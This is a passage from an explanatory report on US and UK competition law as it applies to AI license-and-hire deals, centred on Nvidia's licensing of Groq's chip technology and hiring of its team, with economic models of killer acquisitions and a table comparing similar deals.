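### Whether Nvidia had to report the deal

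Nvidia bought no shares, so its duty to report the deal under the HSR Act depends on whether it acquired assets. The Act has no provision on whether a team of engineers can be an asset.

Nvidia estimated that the technology it licensed would cost $2.5 billion to recreate, but it paid almost seven times that in total. The government could argue that the rest of the price bought a working team with its shared know-how, much as the CMA found that Inflection's team was an enterprise. However, the American law refers to assets, while the British law covers business activities. Employees can also resign and work elsewhere, which suggests that their employer has nothing to sell when they leave.

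Groq's licence to Nvidia was non-exclusive, so Groq kept the right to use the technology and to license it to others. Companies normally do not have to report such a licence to US officials, however much it costs. Officials do treat an exclusive licence to make, use and sell a product as an acquisition of assets, because the owner gives up those rights and the licensee gets something close to ownership.

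The senators argue that Groq's licence is worth much less to anyone else now that the engineers have left. A competitor such as AMD could license the existing designs, but the people best able to improve them work for Nvidia. On this view, hiring the engineers gave Nvidia much of the exclusivity that the contract did not. This argument is probably the government's best way to treat the deal as a purchase of assets, but it is untested because, as Mintz notes, there has been little litigation over license-and-hire deals in AI.

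The deal was clearly larger than the main reporting threshold, which was $126.4 million when Nvidia and Groq made their agreement. The threshold rose to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, according to Torys. Nvidia estimated that the licensed technology alone was worth nearly 20 times the earlier threshold.

The HSR rules also require officials to disregard any "device" that companies use to avoid their duty to report, and to apply the Act to the "substance of the transaction". The senators quote this provision but replace its reference to the HSR Act with "antitrust law", which makes it look broader than it is. The provision helps determine whether companies should have reported a deal, but it does not make the deal illegal for harming competition.

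If a buyer splits a $200 million purchase of a factory into two $100 million contracts to stay below the reporting threshold, officials can ignore the split, because the buyer is really making a single purchase that it had to report. The Groq deal is harder because, even if officials look past its form, they find a licence and a group of new employees, and still have to show that the two together amount to assets. Proof that Nvidia wanted to avoid a review would help them, but it would not settle whether the licence and employees amount to assets.

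The penalties are small for Nvidia. The government can seek a fine for each day that a company breaks the Act, up to a maximum of $53,088 in 2025. A full year would cost about $19 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the price of the deal. Nvidia's net income was $120.1 billion in its last financial year, so it earned the equivalent of a full year's fines in under 90 minutes. A ruling against Nvidia would matter much more as a precedent, because other buyers would then have to report similar deals and wait before completing them.

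### Laws that cover unreported deals

A company that had no duty to report a deal can still face a lawsuit over it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits an acquisition of shares or assets if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The section applies to deals of any size, and the government can sue under it after a deal has closed. The Next Web writes that the case against Nvidia may be difficult because antitrust law generally focuses on changes of control. This is a bigger obstacle in Europe than in the US, because the Clayton Act covers the purchase of "any part" of a company's shares or assets, so the government would not need to show that Nvidia controls Groq.

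A challenger would still need to show that Nvidia acquired an asset, and then predict what Groq would have become without the deal. On such predictions, NAAG cites *United States v. General Dynamics*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a coal merger even though past production made the acquired company look like a strong competitor. The company's reserves were depleted or already committed to customers, so it had little left to compete with. NAAG suggests that the same reasoning can support a challenge when a startup has small sales but a team and technology that could make it an important competitor.

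A 2023 appeals court decision on Illumina's purchase of Grail, the deal that also led to the European ruling on referrals, supports this approach. The court accepted a market that included the research and development of cancer tests, even though only one company had begun to sell such a test. This part of the case would be easier for the government with Groq, because Groq already had a product and customers.

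Defining the market might be the hardest part of a case against the deal. If the market is all AI chips, Groq was tiny. A narrower market for fast inference would make Groq more important, but Nvidia could then point to other companies that design inference chips. The senators' description of inference as more competitive could also help Nvidia, since the loss of one competitor matters less where several others remain. The FTC lost its case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp because the judge rejected its definition of the market.

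Other laws avoid the question of assets altogether.

| Law | What the government would have to show | Main difficulty with Groq |
|---|---|---|
| HSR Act | Nvidia failed to report an acquisition of shares or assets | The licence is non-exclusive, and staff may not count as assets |
| Clayton Act, section 7 | An acquisition of shares or assets may substantially lessen competition | The same doubt about assets, and uncertainty about Groq's future |
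| Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement unreasonably restrained trade | The licence and hiring may also have brought benefits |
| Sherman Act, section 2 | Nvidia gained or kept a monopoly by excluding competitors | Hiring and licensing are usually legitimate ways to compete |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Nvidia used an unfair method of competition | Only the FTC can enforce it, and the Justice Department is investigating |

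Section 2 of the Sherman Act may suit the facts best, because Nvidia's share of the GPU market is so large. The government could argue that Nvidia protected a monopoly by paying a challenger to give up its team, and it would not have to show that engineers are assets. But the government would need stronger proof than under the Clayton Act, which allows a court to act on a probable loss of competition before it happens.

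### Official warnings and the Groq investigation

On 16 January 2026, about three weeks after the deal, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in a television interview that the agency was beginning to examine acqui-hires. Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) quotes him as saying the aim was "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review. According to Mintz, Ferguson said that no single rule could separate a recruitment deal from a reportable acquisition. He suggested that the FTC might publish guidance but was less sure that it should write a formal rule.

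On 4 February, Warren, Blumenthal and Senator Ron Wyden asked the FTC and the Justice Department to examine the Groq deal, Meta's investment in Scale AI and Google's deal with Windsurf. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), they called the deals "de facto mergers" and urged the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. They did not show that any of the deals were illegal, and argued mainly from the form of the deals and the growing size of the buyers.

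On 18 March, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that conduct apparently aimed at getting around merger review concerned him more than a deal whose parties had simply gone through it (Godoy, 2026, *Acquihires, often used by Big Tech, are a ‘red flag’*). He said that the department could end a review early if it found no problem. That may not reassure companies much, since Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai took eight months to complete even though the European Commission found nothing wrong with it.

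Warren and Blumenthal sent their letter to Huang the next day. They asked why Nvidia had not bought Groq, what share of Groq's workforce it had hired or would hire, and whether other companies would still be able to license the LPU designs. The answers would be useful evidence, but both senators belong to the minority party and could not compel Nvidia to reply. Nvidia is not known to have replied publicly.

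On 26 March the FTC's top antitrust official went further than Ferguson had in January, saying that such deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). FTC commissioner Mark Meador has raised a different concern, warning that firms may acquire talent "to preempt rivals from accessing it", even if they have no productive use for it (quoted by Torys). That would harm competition whether or not the firm had to report the deal. Meador's concern does not fit the Groq deal well, since Nvidia quickly put the team's technology into a product.

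The *New York Times* made the Groq investigation public on 9 September. According to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), the Justice Department had opened it shortly after the deal and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Assefi's department was therefore already investigating when he gave his warning in March, although he declined to discuss particular companies. The *Times* reported that the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to unwind the deal.

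Unwinding the deal would be difficult because Nvidia has built a product on the technology and employs the team. A more practical remedy might require Nvidia to license its improvements to competitors or release the recruits from any promise not to leave. Such remedies would help another company compete using LPU technology, but they would not restore the original Groq.

Nvidia has combined licensing and hiring in other deals. In September 2025 it spent more than $900 million to license Enfabrica's technology for connecting AI chips and hire the company's chief executive. The Next Web reports that Nvidia also paid $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, a model developer, and hired 109 of its staff. The article argues that this pattern may matter more to the authorities than any single deal. The pattern suggests that Nvidia regards such deals as a regular alternative to buying a company.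 But Nvidia may value them for their speed as well as for avoiding review, and their effect on competition would differ from one startup to the next.

By early December 2026, the Justice Department was not known to have sued Nvidia or closed the case. Earlier US inquiries into the Microsoft, Amazon and Google deals had not led to a public ruling either, so companies still have no US decision to follow.

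### The argument that hiring is ordinary competition

Nvidia called the Groq deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Its spokesperson said the system promotes innovation, rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers. This defends the result but does not explain why Nvidia did not simply buy the company.

The International Center for Law & Economics defends such deals more fully in *Acquihires and Antitrust*, published in April 2026. It accepts that regulators have reason to suspect firms that exploit gaps between rules. But it argues that these deals are mostly transfers of talent, whose effect on market structure is too short-lived for section 7 of the Clayton Act. It considers the possible harm too speculative for section 1 of the Sherman Act. It also credits the deals with helping founders exit, letting employees move freely and protecting reputations in the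 startup world. If the authorities treated all such deals as suspect, it argues, they would destroy value and spend scarce resources on cases they would probably lose.

Later events support part of this argument. Google's most valuable recruit from Character.AI stayed for less than two years, and the leader of Adept's team left Amazon even sooner. Unlike a factory, a team can leave the firm that acquired it. But the startups did not get these people back when they left, so a startup can lose staff permanently even if the buyer keeps them only briefly.

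Engineers also benefit when large firms compete to hire them. Nvidia can offer higher pay and better equipment than a startup can, and an engineer who wants to leave Groq should be able to accept such an offer. If every group of hires might count as a merger, large firms might recruit more cautiously from small competitors, and some engineers would lose their best offer. A rule that treats some group hires as mergers would have to exempt ordinary recruitment.

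Pittock, writing for the competition policy site ProMarket, argues that antitrust analysis relies on an outdated view of hiring. It treats workers as suppliers and the employer as their customer, so hiring an engineer resembles buying any other input. This works well for a single engineer, whose former employer can find a replacement, but less well when a dominant firm hires a competitor's leaders and core designers at the same time, because the competitor may then be unable to develop its next product.

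As in the Inflection deal, the payment to the startup is the clearest difference from ordinary recruitment. A company that gets nothing when its engineers leave has a strong reason to raise their pay to keep them. Nvidia paid Groq billions of dollars, so Groq's owners could profit from losing their team. The deal rewarded them for giving up the competition for staff that normally protects both workers and customers.

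Competition on the Merits rightly rejects the idea that the deals escape antitrust review. The authorities can investigate them at any time under section 7 and the Sherman Act, but they lose the waiting period, usually 30 days, in which they could have acted while Groq was still intact.

### Evidence that could decide the case

Nvidia and Groq hold much of the relevant evidence. NAAG lists the facts that could help a court judge a startup's future, including its financing, product plans and reputation with customers, and the firms' own documents. The table applies these and some further tests to Groq.

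| Evidence | Would help Nvidia | Would help the government |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the form | Nvidia had no use for Groq's cloud service and wanted the team quickly | The parties planned a purchase, then changed the form to avoid reporting it |
| Licence terms | Groq can license its designs freely and keeps its own improvements | Penalties or limits make other licences unattractive |
| Staff | Groq kept enough engineers to design new chips | Nearly all the chip designers moved |
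| Nvidia's internal documents | They describe Groq as a useful addition to Nvidia's products | They describe Groq as a threat to GPU sales |
| Customers | They had plenty of other inference chips to choose from | They used Groq to obtain lower prices from Nvidia |
| Groq's own plans | It expected to leave the chip business | It expected to grow as an independent chip supplier |

A firm's reason for choosing a deal's form matters mostly under the HSR rules. Under the Clayton and Sherman Acts, the effect on competition matters more, and a firm could have a suspicious motive for a deal that harmed nobody. Investigators may also never see some of the best evidence of motive, such as any advice from Nvidia's lawyers to use a licence to avoid a long review, because US law generally protects confidential legal advice.

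The calculations behind the $14.4 billion of goodwill could also be useful evidence. To justify the price, Nvidia presumably estimated how much the team would add to its future profits. The estimate would support Nvidia's account if most of the value came from new products. But if some of it came from avoiding price cuts or lost sales that competition from Groq would have caused, Nvidia would have put a figure on the benefit of removing a competitor.

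Groq's history since the deal is less reliable evidence. Its move into cloud services could show that it had never been able to challenge Nvidia in chips, or could be a result of losing its chip designers. NAAG warns about the same problem in the Meta litigation, where the market had changed greatly by the time of the trial. A court should look first at what the companies and their customers expected in December 2025. The Justice Department has an advantage because it began to investigate within weeks of the deal, while the FTC sued Meta years after Meta bought Instagram.

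If another chip company licensed Groq's technology and built a competitive product from it, Nvidia could show that its own licence was non-exclusive in practice. But if no company wanted a licence even on reasonable terms, that would support the senators' view that most of the value left Groq with the team.

### Proposals to change the rules

The dispute over the reporting form that companies submit under the HSR Act has little bearing on deals like Groq's. The FTC had expanded the form, and a federal court in Texas struck down the change in early 2026, according to Competition on the Merits. The form determines how much information companies provide when they report a deal, not which deals they must report, so Nvidia's position would have been the same under either version.

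Guidance from the FTC would be more relevant. It could explain when a licence and a group of hires together count as an acquisition of assets, perhaps by looking at the share of the technical team that moves and whether the buyer pays the startup for more than the licence. Ervine, on the legal site DealLawyers.com, advises companies to consider commenting if the FTC seeks views on a draft, and until then to ask whether an authority might see a deal's structure as a way to avoid reporting it. No such guidance is known to have appeared by early December 2026. Guidance would have limited force, because a court could read the Act differently.

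The FTC could instead write a binding rule, as it has done for drug licences. Since 2013, drug companies have had to report a licence that transfers all commercially significant rights to a patent, even if the owner keeps limited rights such as manufacturing. A similar rule for technology companies could cover a non-exclusive licence if the buyer also hires most of the people who developed the technology. That would define an asset more broadly than the drug rule did, and business groups would probably challenge it after their victory in Texas.

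Congress could remove the doubt by amending the HSR Act to cover such deals. In their letters, the senators ask the agencies to enforce existing law and do not propose new wording, and Congress is not known to have passed any change. A new law would need a clear boundary. Covering every group of hires would burden ordinary recruitment, but if the law applied only when more than half of a team moved, buyers could avoid it by hiring half or fewer. A test based on payments to the startup would be harder to avoid, because founders and investors are unlikely to let a team leave without payment.

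Some antitrust lawyers doubt that the law needs to change. Cornerstone Research describes an American Bar Association panel in May 2026 on whether there is a real gap in enforcement. If the Justice Department can use the Clayton or Sherman Act against Nvidia, the gap is mainly one of timing. If a court holds that a team and a non-exclusive licence are not assets, the agencies will have to rely on the Sherman and FTC Acts, and Congress will have a stronger reason to change the law.

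## What economic theory says about buying a startup that is short of money

A startup that is short of money will usually accept a lower price, which can make a sale more likely. But if it cannot pay to develop its product, it is also less of a threat to a large firm, so the firm has less reason to buy it. A small example shows how the two effects interact.

### An illustration of the bargaining

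The numbers in this example are invented. An incumbent (a firm already established in a market) earns 80 while it has the market to itself. A startup has a new product that costs 10 to develop. If the startup develops it, the two firms compete, and the incumbent earns 50 and the startup 30. If the incumbent buys the startup and develops the product itself, it earns 100 from the old and new products together. The startup finds funding with probability p, and both firms know p.

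If the startup stays independent, it makes 20 if it finds funding and nothing if it does not, so its outside option is worth 20p, and it will accept no less. Without a deal, the incumbent can expect 80 − 30p, because it loses 30 if the startup finds funding. With a deal, the incumbent makes 90 after development costs, so it will pay up to 10 + 30p for the startup. The joint gain is the difference between the highest price the incumbent will pay and the lowest the startup will accept, which is 10 + 10p.

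| Chance of funding | Least the startup accepts | Most the incumbent pays | Joint gain | Price if they split the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

As funding becomes less likely, the price falls from 30 to 5 and the joint gain halves. The two firms have a reason to make a deal in all three cases, so scarcity makes the startup cheaper without making a sale more likely. Scarcity can even prevent a sale. If legal fees, delay and the risk of a merger review cost the two firms 12 in total, a deal is still worthwhile when the chance of funding is 50 per cent, but not when it is zero.

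The source of the gain also depends on the startup's chance of funding. When funding is certain, the product will reach customers with or without the deal, so the whole gain of 20 comes from avoiding competition and the purchase would hurt customers. When the startup has no chance of funding, the whole gain of 10 comes from a product that nobody else would have developed, so the purchase would help customers.

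Scarce funding causes more sales only if a startup with plenty of money has some further reason to refuse. Suppose the founders value running their own company at another 25, provided it has funding. The joint gain from a sale is then 10 − 15p, where p is the chance of funding, so they sell only if p is below two-thirds. Founders who are more optimistic than the buyer would behave similarly. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, had ample funding when it refused OpenAI in 2025, although it accepted a much higher price from SpaceX a year later.

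### A product the buyer would rather stop

If development costs 25 instead of 10, the startup would still go ahead with enough funding, since it would earn 30. The incumbent would not, because the new product would take customers from its own product and so raise its earnings by only 20. Economists call this reluctance the replacement effect.

The incumbent may still buy the startup to stop the project, in what is called a killer acquisition. If the startup refuses to sell, it can expect to earn 5p, where p is the probability that it gets funding. The incumbent will pay up to 30p to avoid competition, so the joint gain from a sale is 25p. If funding is certain, any price between 5 and 30 leaves both firms better off. If the startup has no chance of funding, the incumbent has no reason to buy it, because the project will fail anyway.

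A firm gains nothing by paying to stop a project that nobody would have funded. Scarce funding therefore makes killer acquisitions less likely, and it gives a buyer accused of one a possible defence.

### Why an authority might block expensive purchases

Buyers and competition authorities often know less about a startup's prospects than the startup does. *Shelving or developing?* (Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino, 2022) studies how an authority should respond. In the paper's model, a startup is "viable" if it can develop its product alone and "unviable" if it lacks something essential, such as money or management skill. The startup knows which it is, while the buyer and the authority know only the probability that it is viable.

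The competition authority first commits to a standard for approving acquisitions. The buyer then makes an offer, which the startup accepts or refuses. The authority sees the price before deciding whether to approve the deal. Whoever then owns the project chooses whether to develop or shelve it.

In the example with a development cost of 10, a viable startup refuses any offer below 20, while an unviable one accepts almost anything. The buyer therefore chooses between offering almost nothing and offering 20. If it offers almost nothing, an unviable startup accepts, but a viable one refuses and competes with the buyer. If it offers 20, either kind accepts, so the buyer sometimes overpays but never faces competition from the startup. Offering 20 is more profitable when the startup is more than 50 per cent likely to be viable.

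Suppose the chance is 60 per cent, and customers gain 20 from the incumbent's existing product alone, 30 if the incumbent sells both products, and 60 if the two firms compete. Adding profits and subtracting the cost of development gives the expected benefit to society.

| Outcome | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| No purchase | 118 |
| The buyer offers 20, and any startup accepts | 120 |
| The buyer offers almost nothing, and only an unviable startup accepts | 126 |

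An authority that looked at the offer of 20 on its own would approve it, because 120 is better than 118. But if the buyer knows that the authority will block any price of 20 or more, it makes the low offer instead, and society gets 126. The unviable startup's product reaches the market, and the viable startup stays independent and competes. Fumagalli and her co-authors therefore conclude that the best policy blocks high-price purchases, even when some of them would do good. They would allow an exception if the firms prove other large benefits, such as lower costs.

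An earlier version, by Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino (2020), concentrates on financing and explains how a worthwhile project can fail to find investors. Suppose the project costs 25 and would earn 30, but the founders could gain 12 for themselves by neglecting it. Investors must leave the founders at least 12 of the earnings to keep them working. That leaves at most 18 for the investors, so they will invest no more than 18 and the founders must supply the other 7. Founders of an AI developer can rarely pay such a share of the cost of training a large model, so this problem could be serious for them.

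If investors expect a rich incumbent to buy a startup after it has developed its product, they will fund founders who have less money of their own. A ban on such later purchases could therefore make funding scarcer. But Fumagalli and colleagues find that allowing these later purchases is best only when funding problems are severe, the incumbent would have shelved the project after an early purchase, and the lost competition does little harm.

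### Where license-and-hire deals do not fit

An authority can apply a rule about prices only if it knows the price. It may never review a license-and-hire deal, and firms can divide the payment in such a deal among a licence fee, a waiver and the recruits' pay. For example, the $650 million Microsoft paid Inflection did not include the pay of the people Microsoft hired. If authorities objected to high prices, firms could move more of the payment into salaries.

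The theory also assumes that a startup that cannot continue alone has almost no outside option, although its researchers may have excellent options elsewhere. Character.AI was short of money, yet Google paid far more than the startup's last valuation because it wanted Noam Shazeer back. A competition authority that took the high price as evidence that Character.AI could have survived alone would probably have been wrong.

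Other assumptions fit some deals better than others. Adept could not easily fund the development of general intelligence but might have funded a smaller agent business, so it was neither clearly viable nor clearly unviable. Microsoft had invested in Inflection and shared a director with it, so it probably knew a great deal about Inflection's finances.

The most recent version of *Shelving or developing?* relaxes two of these assumptions. If the buyer knows more than the startup, a high price usually shows that the startup is viable, and blocking high-price purchases is usually still the best policy. The exception is when the buyer would develop the product and a lenient policy would lead it to also acquire some unviable startups.

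If several firms want to develop the product, they may bid up the price even of an unviable startup, so a high price is then weak evidence that the startup was viable. This is a practical problem, since OpenAI and Google both wanted Windsurf's team. Buyers who would shelve the project have no reason to outbid each other, since each benefits if a competitor pays to remove the threat.

A ban on high prices could also discourage people from starting companies, because they would expect to earn less from selling them. This does not harm society if the buyer would have shelved the startup's work, but it may if the buyer would have developed it.

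The same version of *Shelving or developing?* proposes a practical test that compares the purchase price per dollar of revenue or per employee with the market values of similar companies. Of 730 purchases by Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, only 34 had enough data, and the test flagged 30 of those as high-price. This is weak evidence about startups because the comparison uses listed companies and the cut-off, the 75th percentile, was arbitrary. Almost any such test would also flag a startup with a handful of valuable researchers and no revenue.

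### What happened to drug projects after a purchase

The best-known evidence of killer acquisitions comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. Drug projects go through standard stages and leave records of patents, trials and approvals, so the researchers could see whether work continued after a project changed owners.

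"Killer Acquisitions" counted a purchased drug project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. Before the purchase, overlapping projects progressed at about the same rate as others. Afterwards, they were 23.4 per cent less likely to show any development activity in a given year than purchased projects without an overlap. The difference was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, where a buyer has more profit to protect. It was also larger when the patent on the buyer's own drug had many years to run.

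Cunningham and colleagues estimated that pure killer acquisitions made up between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of all purchases, or 46 to 63 a year. They assumed that some buyers of overlapping projects stopped all development and that the rest behaved like ordinary buyers. They call these estimates conservative because some buyers may have continued a project for a while before stopping it.

Purchases of overlapping projects also clustered just below the value at which buyers normally had to report such deals to the US authorities. Owners had discontinued 94.6 per cent of the projects in deals just below that value, compared with 83.3 per cent just above it. There was no such difference around a lower value with no legal significance. This suggests that some buyers chose the size of a deal to avoid a review.

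One alternative explanation is that the buyers were salvaging projects that were already failing, which is close to the funding explanation for AI deals. If so, development should have slowed before the purchase, and overlapping projects should have sold for less. Cunningham and colleagues found neither pattern. They also found little sign that buyers bought the companies for their staff. Only 22 per cent of the purchased companies' inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did obtained about 30 per cent fewer patents than before.

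That last finding is a strong reason not to apply the numbers to AI, because most drug inventors went elsewhere, whereas Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff. A drug patent also lets its owner keep a compound off the market for years, while the people who built an AI model can leave and build another. Cunningham and colleagues mention weaker patent protection, the value of staff and a lack of data as difficulties in studying technology companies.

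The outcomes also differ: incumbents in the drug study sometimes paid to stop a competing project, while Amazon and Nvidia turned the work of the Adept and Groq teams into products.

Comparing projects after a purchase also leaves out some possible benefits, because the hope of selling to a large company may persuade people to start drug projects. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not conclude that killer acquisitions make society worse off overall, but they doubt that allowing such purchases is the best way to encourage new projects.

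### Hiring a team to keep it from a competitor

Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025), in *Startup Acquisitions*, ask whether buying a startup can do harm even if the startup would never have competed with the buyer. In their model, two firms compete in one market, and the startup operates in a different one. Either firm can buy the startup and put the startup's staff to work on its own products. The better the team suits the buyer, the more the buyer gains.

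A firm may buy a startup that is a bad match to keep its competitor from hiring the team. Suppose two firms each earn 100, and the startup would earn 20 on its own. A badly matched buyer would pay 20 for the team but earn only 10 more, so it would lose 10. But if its competitor hired the team and turned out to be a good match, the first firm's earnings would fall from 100 to 70. It would therefore accept the loss of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 30 if it thought the chance of a good match was at least one in three.

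Benkert, Letina and Liu call this talent hoarding. It does harm because the team would have produced more at the startup, and perhaps more still at the competitor. A firm that buys technology it cannot use well can license it to a competitor that can, and both firms gain, but a firm cannot sell its engineers in the same way.

Scarce funding leads to more deals here, a clearer effect than in the first example. If the startup's own prospects fall from 20 to 14, a badly matched buyer loses only 4 on the purchase, so buying is justified if there is at least about a 13 per cent chance that the competitor would be a good match. The buyer's fear does not fade as the startup runs out of money, because the competitor could still hire the team. If the startup's prospects fall below 10, however, the team is more productive even at the badly matched buyer than at the startup, and the purchase may be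 better than leaving the startup alone.

The effect on consumers depends on how good the match is, which an authority can rarely observe. Benkert and colleagues find that a ban is most likely to help when the chance of a good match is moderate. If the chance is low, badly matched firms do not hoard staff. If it is high, most buyers make good use of the staff, and a ban would prevent useful deals.

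They also find that a minority stake can serve the same purpose if it lets the investor block a competitor's offer. Such stakes cost less than full purchases and so would be more common, but they would do less damage because the team would keep working at the startup. Meta's non-voting shares in Scale AI gave it no formal power to block a competitor's offer.

The theory best fits small startups that one firm discovers before its competitors do. Benkert and colleagues expect less hoarding when several firms know about the startup and bid at the same time, or when the startup can bargain for a large share of the gain. The founders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were already famous in the industry, and several large firms were interested in some of them. But Benkert and colleagues expect more hoarding where a dominant firm faces a challenger, which is closer to Nvidia's position when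 it hired Groq's team.

Talent hoarding can also lead to more layoffs when business conditions worsen, because firms have hired people they had little use for. Hoarding could explain why Amazon closed the laboratory it built around Adept's team, but a change in Amazon's priorities could explain it equally well. Evidence of hoarding would have to come from the buyer's documents, which might record executives discussing how to keep a team away from a competitor, with no plan for the team's work.

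### What a failing firm has to prove

In competition law, a startup's shortage of money matters mainly through the failing-firm defence, the argument that the startup would have left the market even without the acquisition. The main US precedent is *Citizen Publishing v. United States*, a 1969 Supreme Court case about two Tucson newspapers. The parties have to show that the target is close to failure, has little hope of recovering through bankruptcy reorganisation, and has no other available buyer.

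The UK's CMA similarly asks whether the firm would have left the market without the deal, whether there was another buyer or investor who would have harmed competition substantially less, and whether the firm's exit would have been worse for competition than the deal. It sets out these questions in *Anticipated acquisition by Amazon of a minority shareholding and certain rights* (2020). The last question matters because a failed firm's customers may move to several competitors, whereas a buyer might take them all.

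Companies rarely succeed with this argument. In 2020 the law firm Akin Gump described Amazon's investment in the food delivery company Deliveroo as one of the few such cases in the UK, but the CMA later changed its mind.

### Amazon and Deliveroo, 2020

In May 2019, Deliveroo agreed to let Amazon lead a funding round and take a 16 per cent stake. Deliveroo was growing quickly but losing money, and it relied on regular funding rounds to pay its bills. The CMA found that the stake and a seat on the board would let Amazon influence Deliveroo's policy. In December 2019 it opened an in-depth investigation, partly because the investment might discourage Amazon from returning to restaurant delivery in the UK.

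Then the pandemic closed many of the restaurants that Deliveroo served, including major chains, and its revenue fell sharply. Deliveroo argued that it would fail without Amazon's money. On 17 April 2020, the CMA provisionally agreed. It found that existing shareholders could not realistically provide more money, new investors would take too long, and lenders were unlikely to help. Only two other large restaurant platforms, Just Eat and Uber Eats, operated in the UK, so the CMA concluded that losing Deliveroo would do more damage than Amazon's investment.

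The CMA did not accept that Deliveroo's earlier dependence on investors was enough to make it a failing firm. Other investors had shown interest in 2019, so without the pandemic Deliveroo would not have qualified. The CMA also disregarded financial problems caused by the deal, including the risks of a long merger review. A startup that stops looking for money after signing a deal therefore cannot use the resulting shortage to justify that deal.

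Deliveroo recovered within weeks. More people ordered food at home than the CMA had expected, and many of their orders went to small independent restaurants. The CMA dropped the failing-firm finding and completed the assessment it had tried to avoid. On 4 August 2020 it cleared the investment because a 16 per cent stake was too small to reduce competition substantially. It warned that a larger stake could lead to another investigation.

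The law firm Slaughter and May saw a tension between how the CMA treated evidence of failure in the Deliveroo case and how it treats potential competition in fast-changing markets. Both require predicting what a young company would do without the deal. Deliveroo's recovery shows how unreliable such a prediction can be, even with full access to a company's accounts. If the CMA had closed the case in April, it would have permitted the investment because it expected Deliveroo to fail, which did not happen.

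### Would a startup without its next round qualify?

A startup would rarely qualify as a failing firm just because it could not raise its next round, since it might still be able to raise money at a lower valuation or cut its costs. It would need to show that existing and new investors had both refused to fund it, that cutting costs would not save it, and that nobody else would buy it.

Among the startups in the main license-and-hire deals, Character.AI came closest to qualifying for the failing-firm defence. But the $2.7 billion that Google paid makes it hard to argue that no other buyer would have offered anything. The 2010 and 2023 US merger guidelines treat any offer above the liquidation value of a company's assets as a reasonable alternative, so a competing bid could defeat the defence even if it was a small fraction of Google's.

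The companies in a license-and-hire deal would also find it awkward to tell a competition authority that the startup had been about to close. The startup continues to exist after the deal, often with cash from the buyer, and both sides usually stress its independence. In Inflection's case, the CMA assumed that the startup would have continued to compete without the deal.

Closure might also be better for competition than the deal. If an AI startup closes, its engineers may join several companies or start new ones, instead of all going to one dominant firm. If the startup's main asset is its staff, the parties would therefore have trouble with the CMA's third question, even if they could prove that the startup had run out of money.

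A startup that fails these tests can still argue that a lack of money made it a weak competitor, much as the company in *General Dynamics* had too few coal reserves to compete. It need not prove that it was about to close, so the argument suits a company with a few months of cash and no promising investors. But an authority would want to see which investors the startup approached, what terms it asked for, and whether it had refused money at a lower valuation.

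## What the deals have in common, and whether funding drove them

Reporters described stalled talks with investors at only one of the nine startups in the table below, Character.AI. The table compares each deal's price with the startup's last valuation, which covers the whole company, even where the buyer took only a licence and some of the staff. Covariant's price is an unproven allegation from the whistleblower's complaint.

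| Deal and form | Last funding | Trouble raising money | Other interest | Price against last valuation | Who was paid | What remained | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Google, 2024, license-and-hire | $150m at $1bn, March 2023 | Talks stalled | Meta, Elon Musk | 2.5 times | Investors and employees | Chatbot service, bankrupt in 2026 | US inquiry, no public result |
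| Adept and Amazon, 2024, license-and-hire | $350m at $1bn or more, March 2023 | Called fundraising a distraction | Microsoft, Meta | Less than half | Investors, roughly repaid | About 20 staff | Informal US inquiry, no public result |
| Inflection and Microsoft, 2024, license-and-hire | $1.3bn at $4bn, June 2023 | None reported | None reported | About a sixth | Investors | Supplier of models to businesses | Cleared in the UK |
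| Covariant and Amazon, 2024, license-and-hire | $75m at $625m, April 2023 | None reported | None reported | About 61 per cent | Mainly founders, reportedly | Robotics supplier | US review of complaint, no public result |
| Run:ai and Nvidia, 2024, full purchase | – | None reported | None reported | – ($700m) | Shareholders | No independent company | Cleared in the EU |
| Scale AI and Meta, 2025, 49 per cent stake | $13.8bn valuation, 2024 | None reported | None reported | 2.1 times | Shareholders, including staff | Most of the company | No known review |
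| Windsurf and Google, 2025, license-and-hire | Seeking money at $2.85bn, February 2025 | None reported | OpenAI, $3bn | 84 per cent of the valuation sought | Investors and recruits, then other staff through Cognition | Product and most staff, sold to Cognition | No known review |
| Groq and Nvidia, 2025, license-and-hire | $750m at $6.9bn, September 2025 | None reported | None reported | About 2.5 times | Groq, division undisclosed | Cloud service | US investigation open |
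| Cursor and SpaceX, 2026, full purchase | $2.3bn at $29.3bn, November 2025 | None reported | OpenAI, refused in 2025 | About twice | Shareholders, in SpaceX shares | No independent company | Regulatory steps completed |

The four license-and-hire deals of 2024 came 9 to 17 months after each startup's last round. Startups usually raise a round every 18 to 24 months, so all four would soon have had to approach investors. This timing is the strongest evidence in the table that the need for funding drove the deals. The later deals do not fit the pattern. Groq had raised $750 million only three months before its deal, and Scale AI passed at least some of Meta's money to its shareholders.

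Prices seem to have depended more on how much the buyer wanted particular people, and on how optimistic the last investors had been, than on how much cash the startup had left. Character.AI had the clearest funding trouble, yet Google paid about the same multiple of the startup's last valuation as Nvidia paid for Groq's technology and team. Microsoft paid about a sixth of Inflection's valuation, although Inflection had no reported funding trouble.

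### Which startups were short of money

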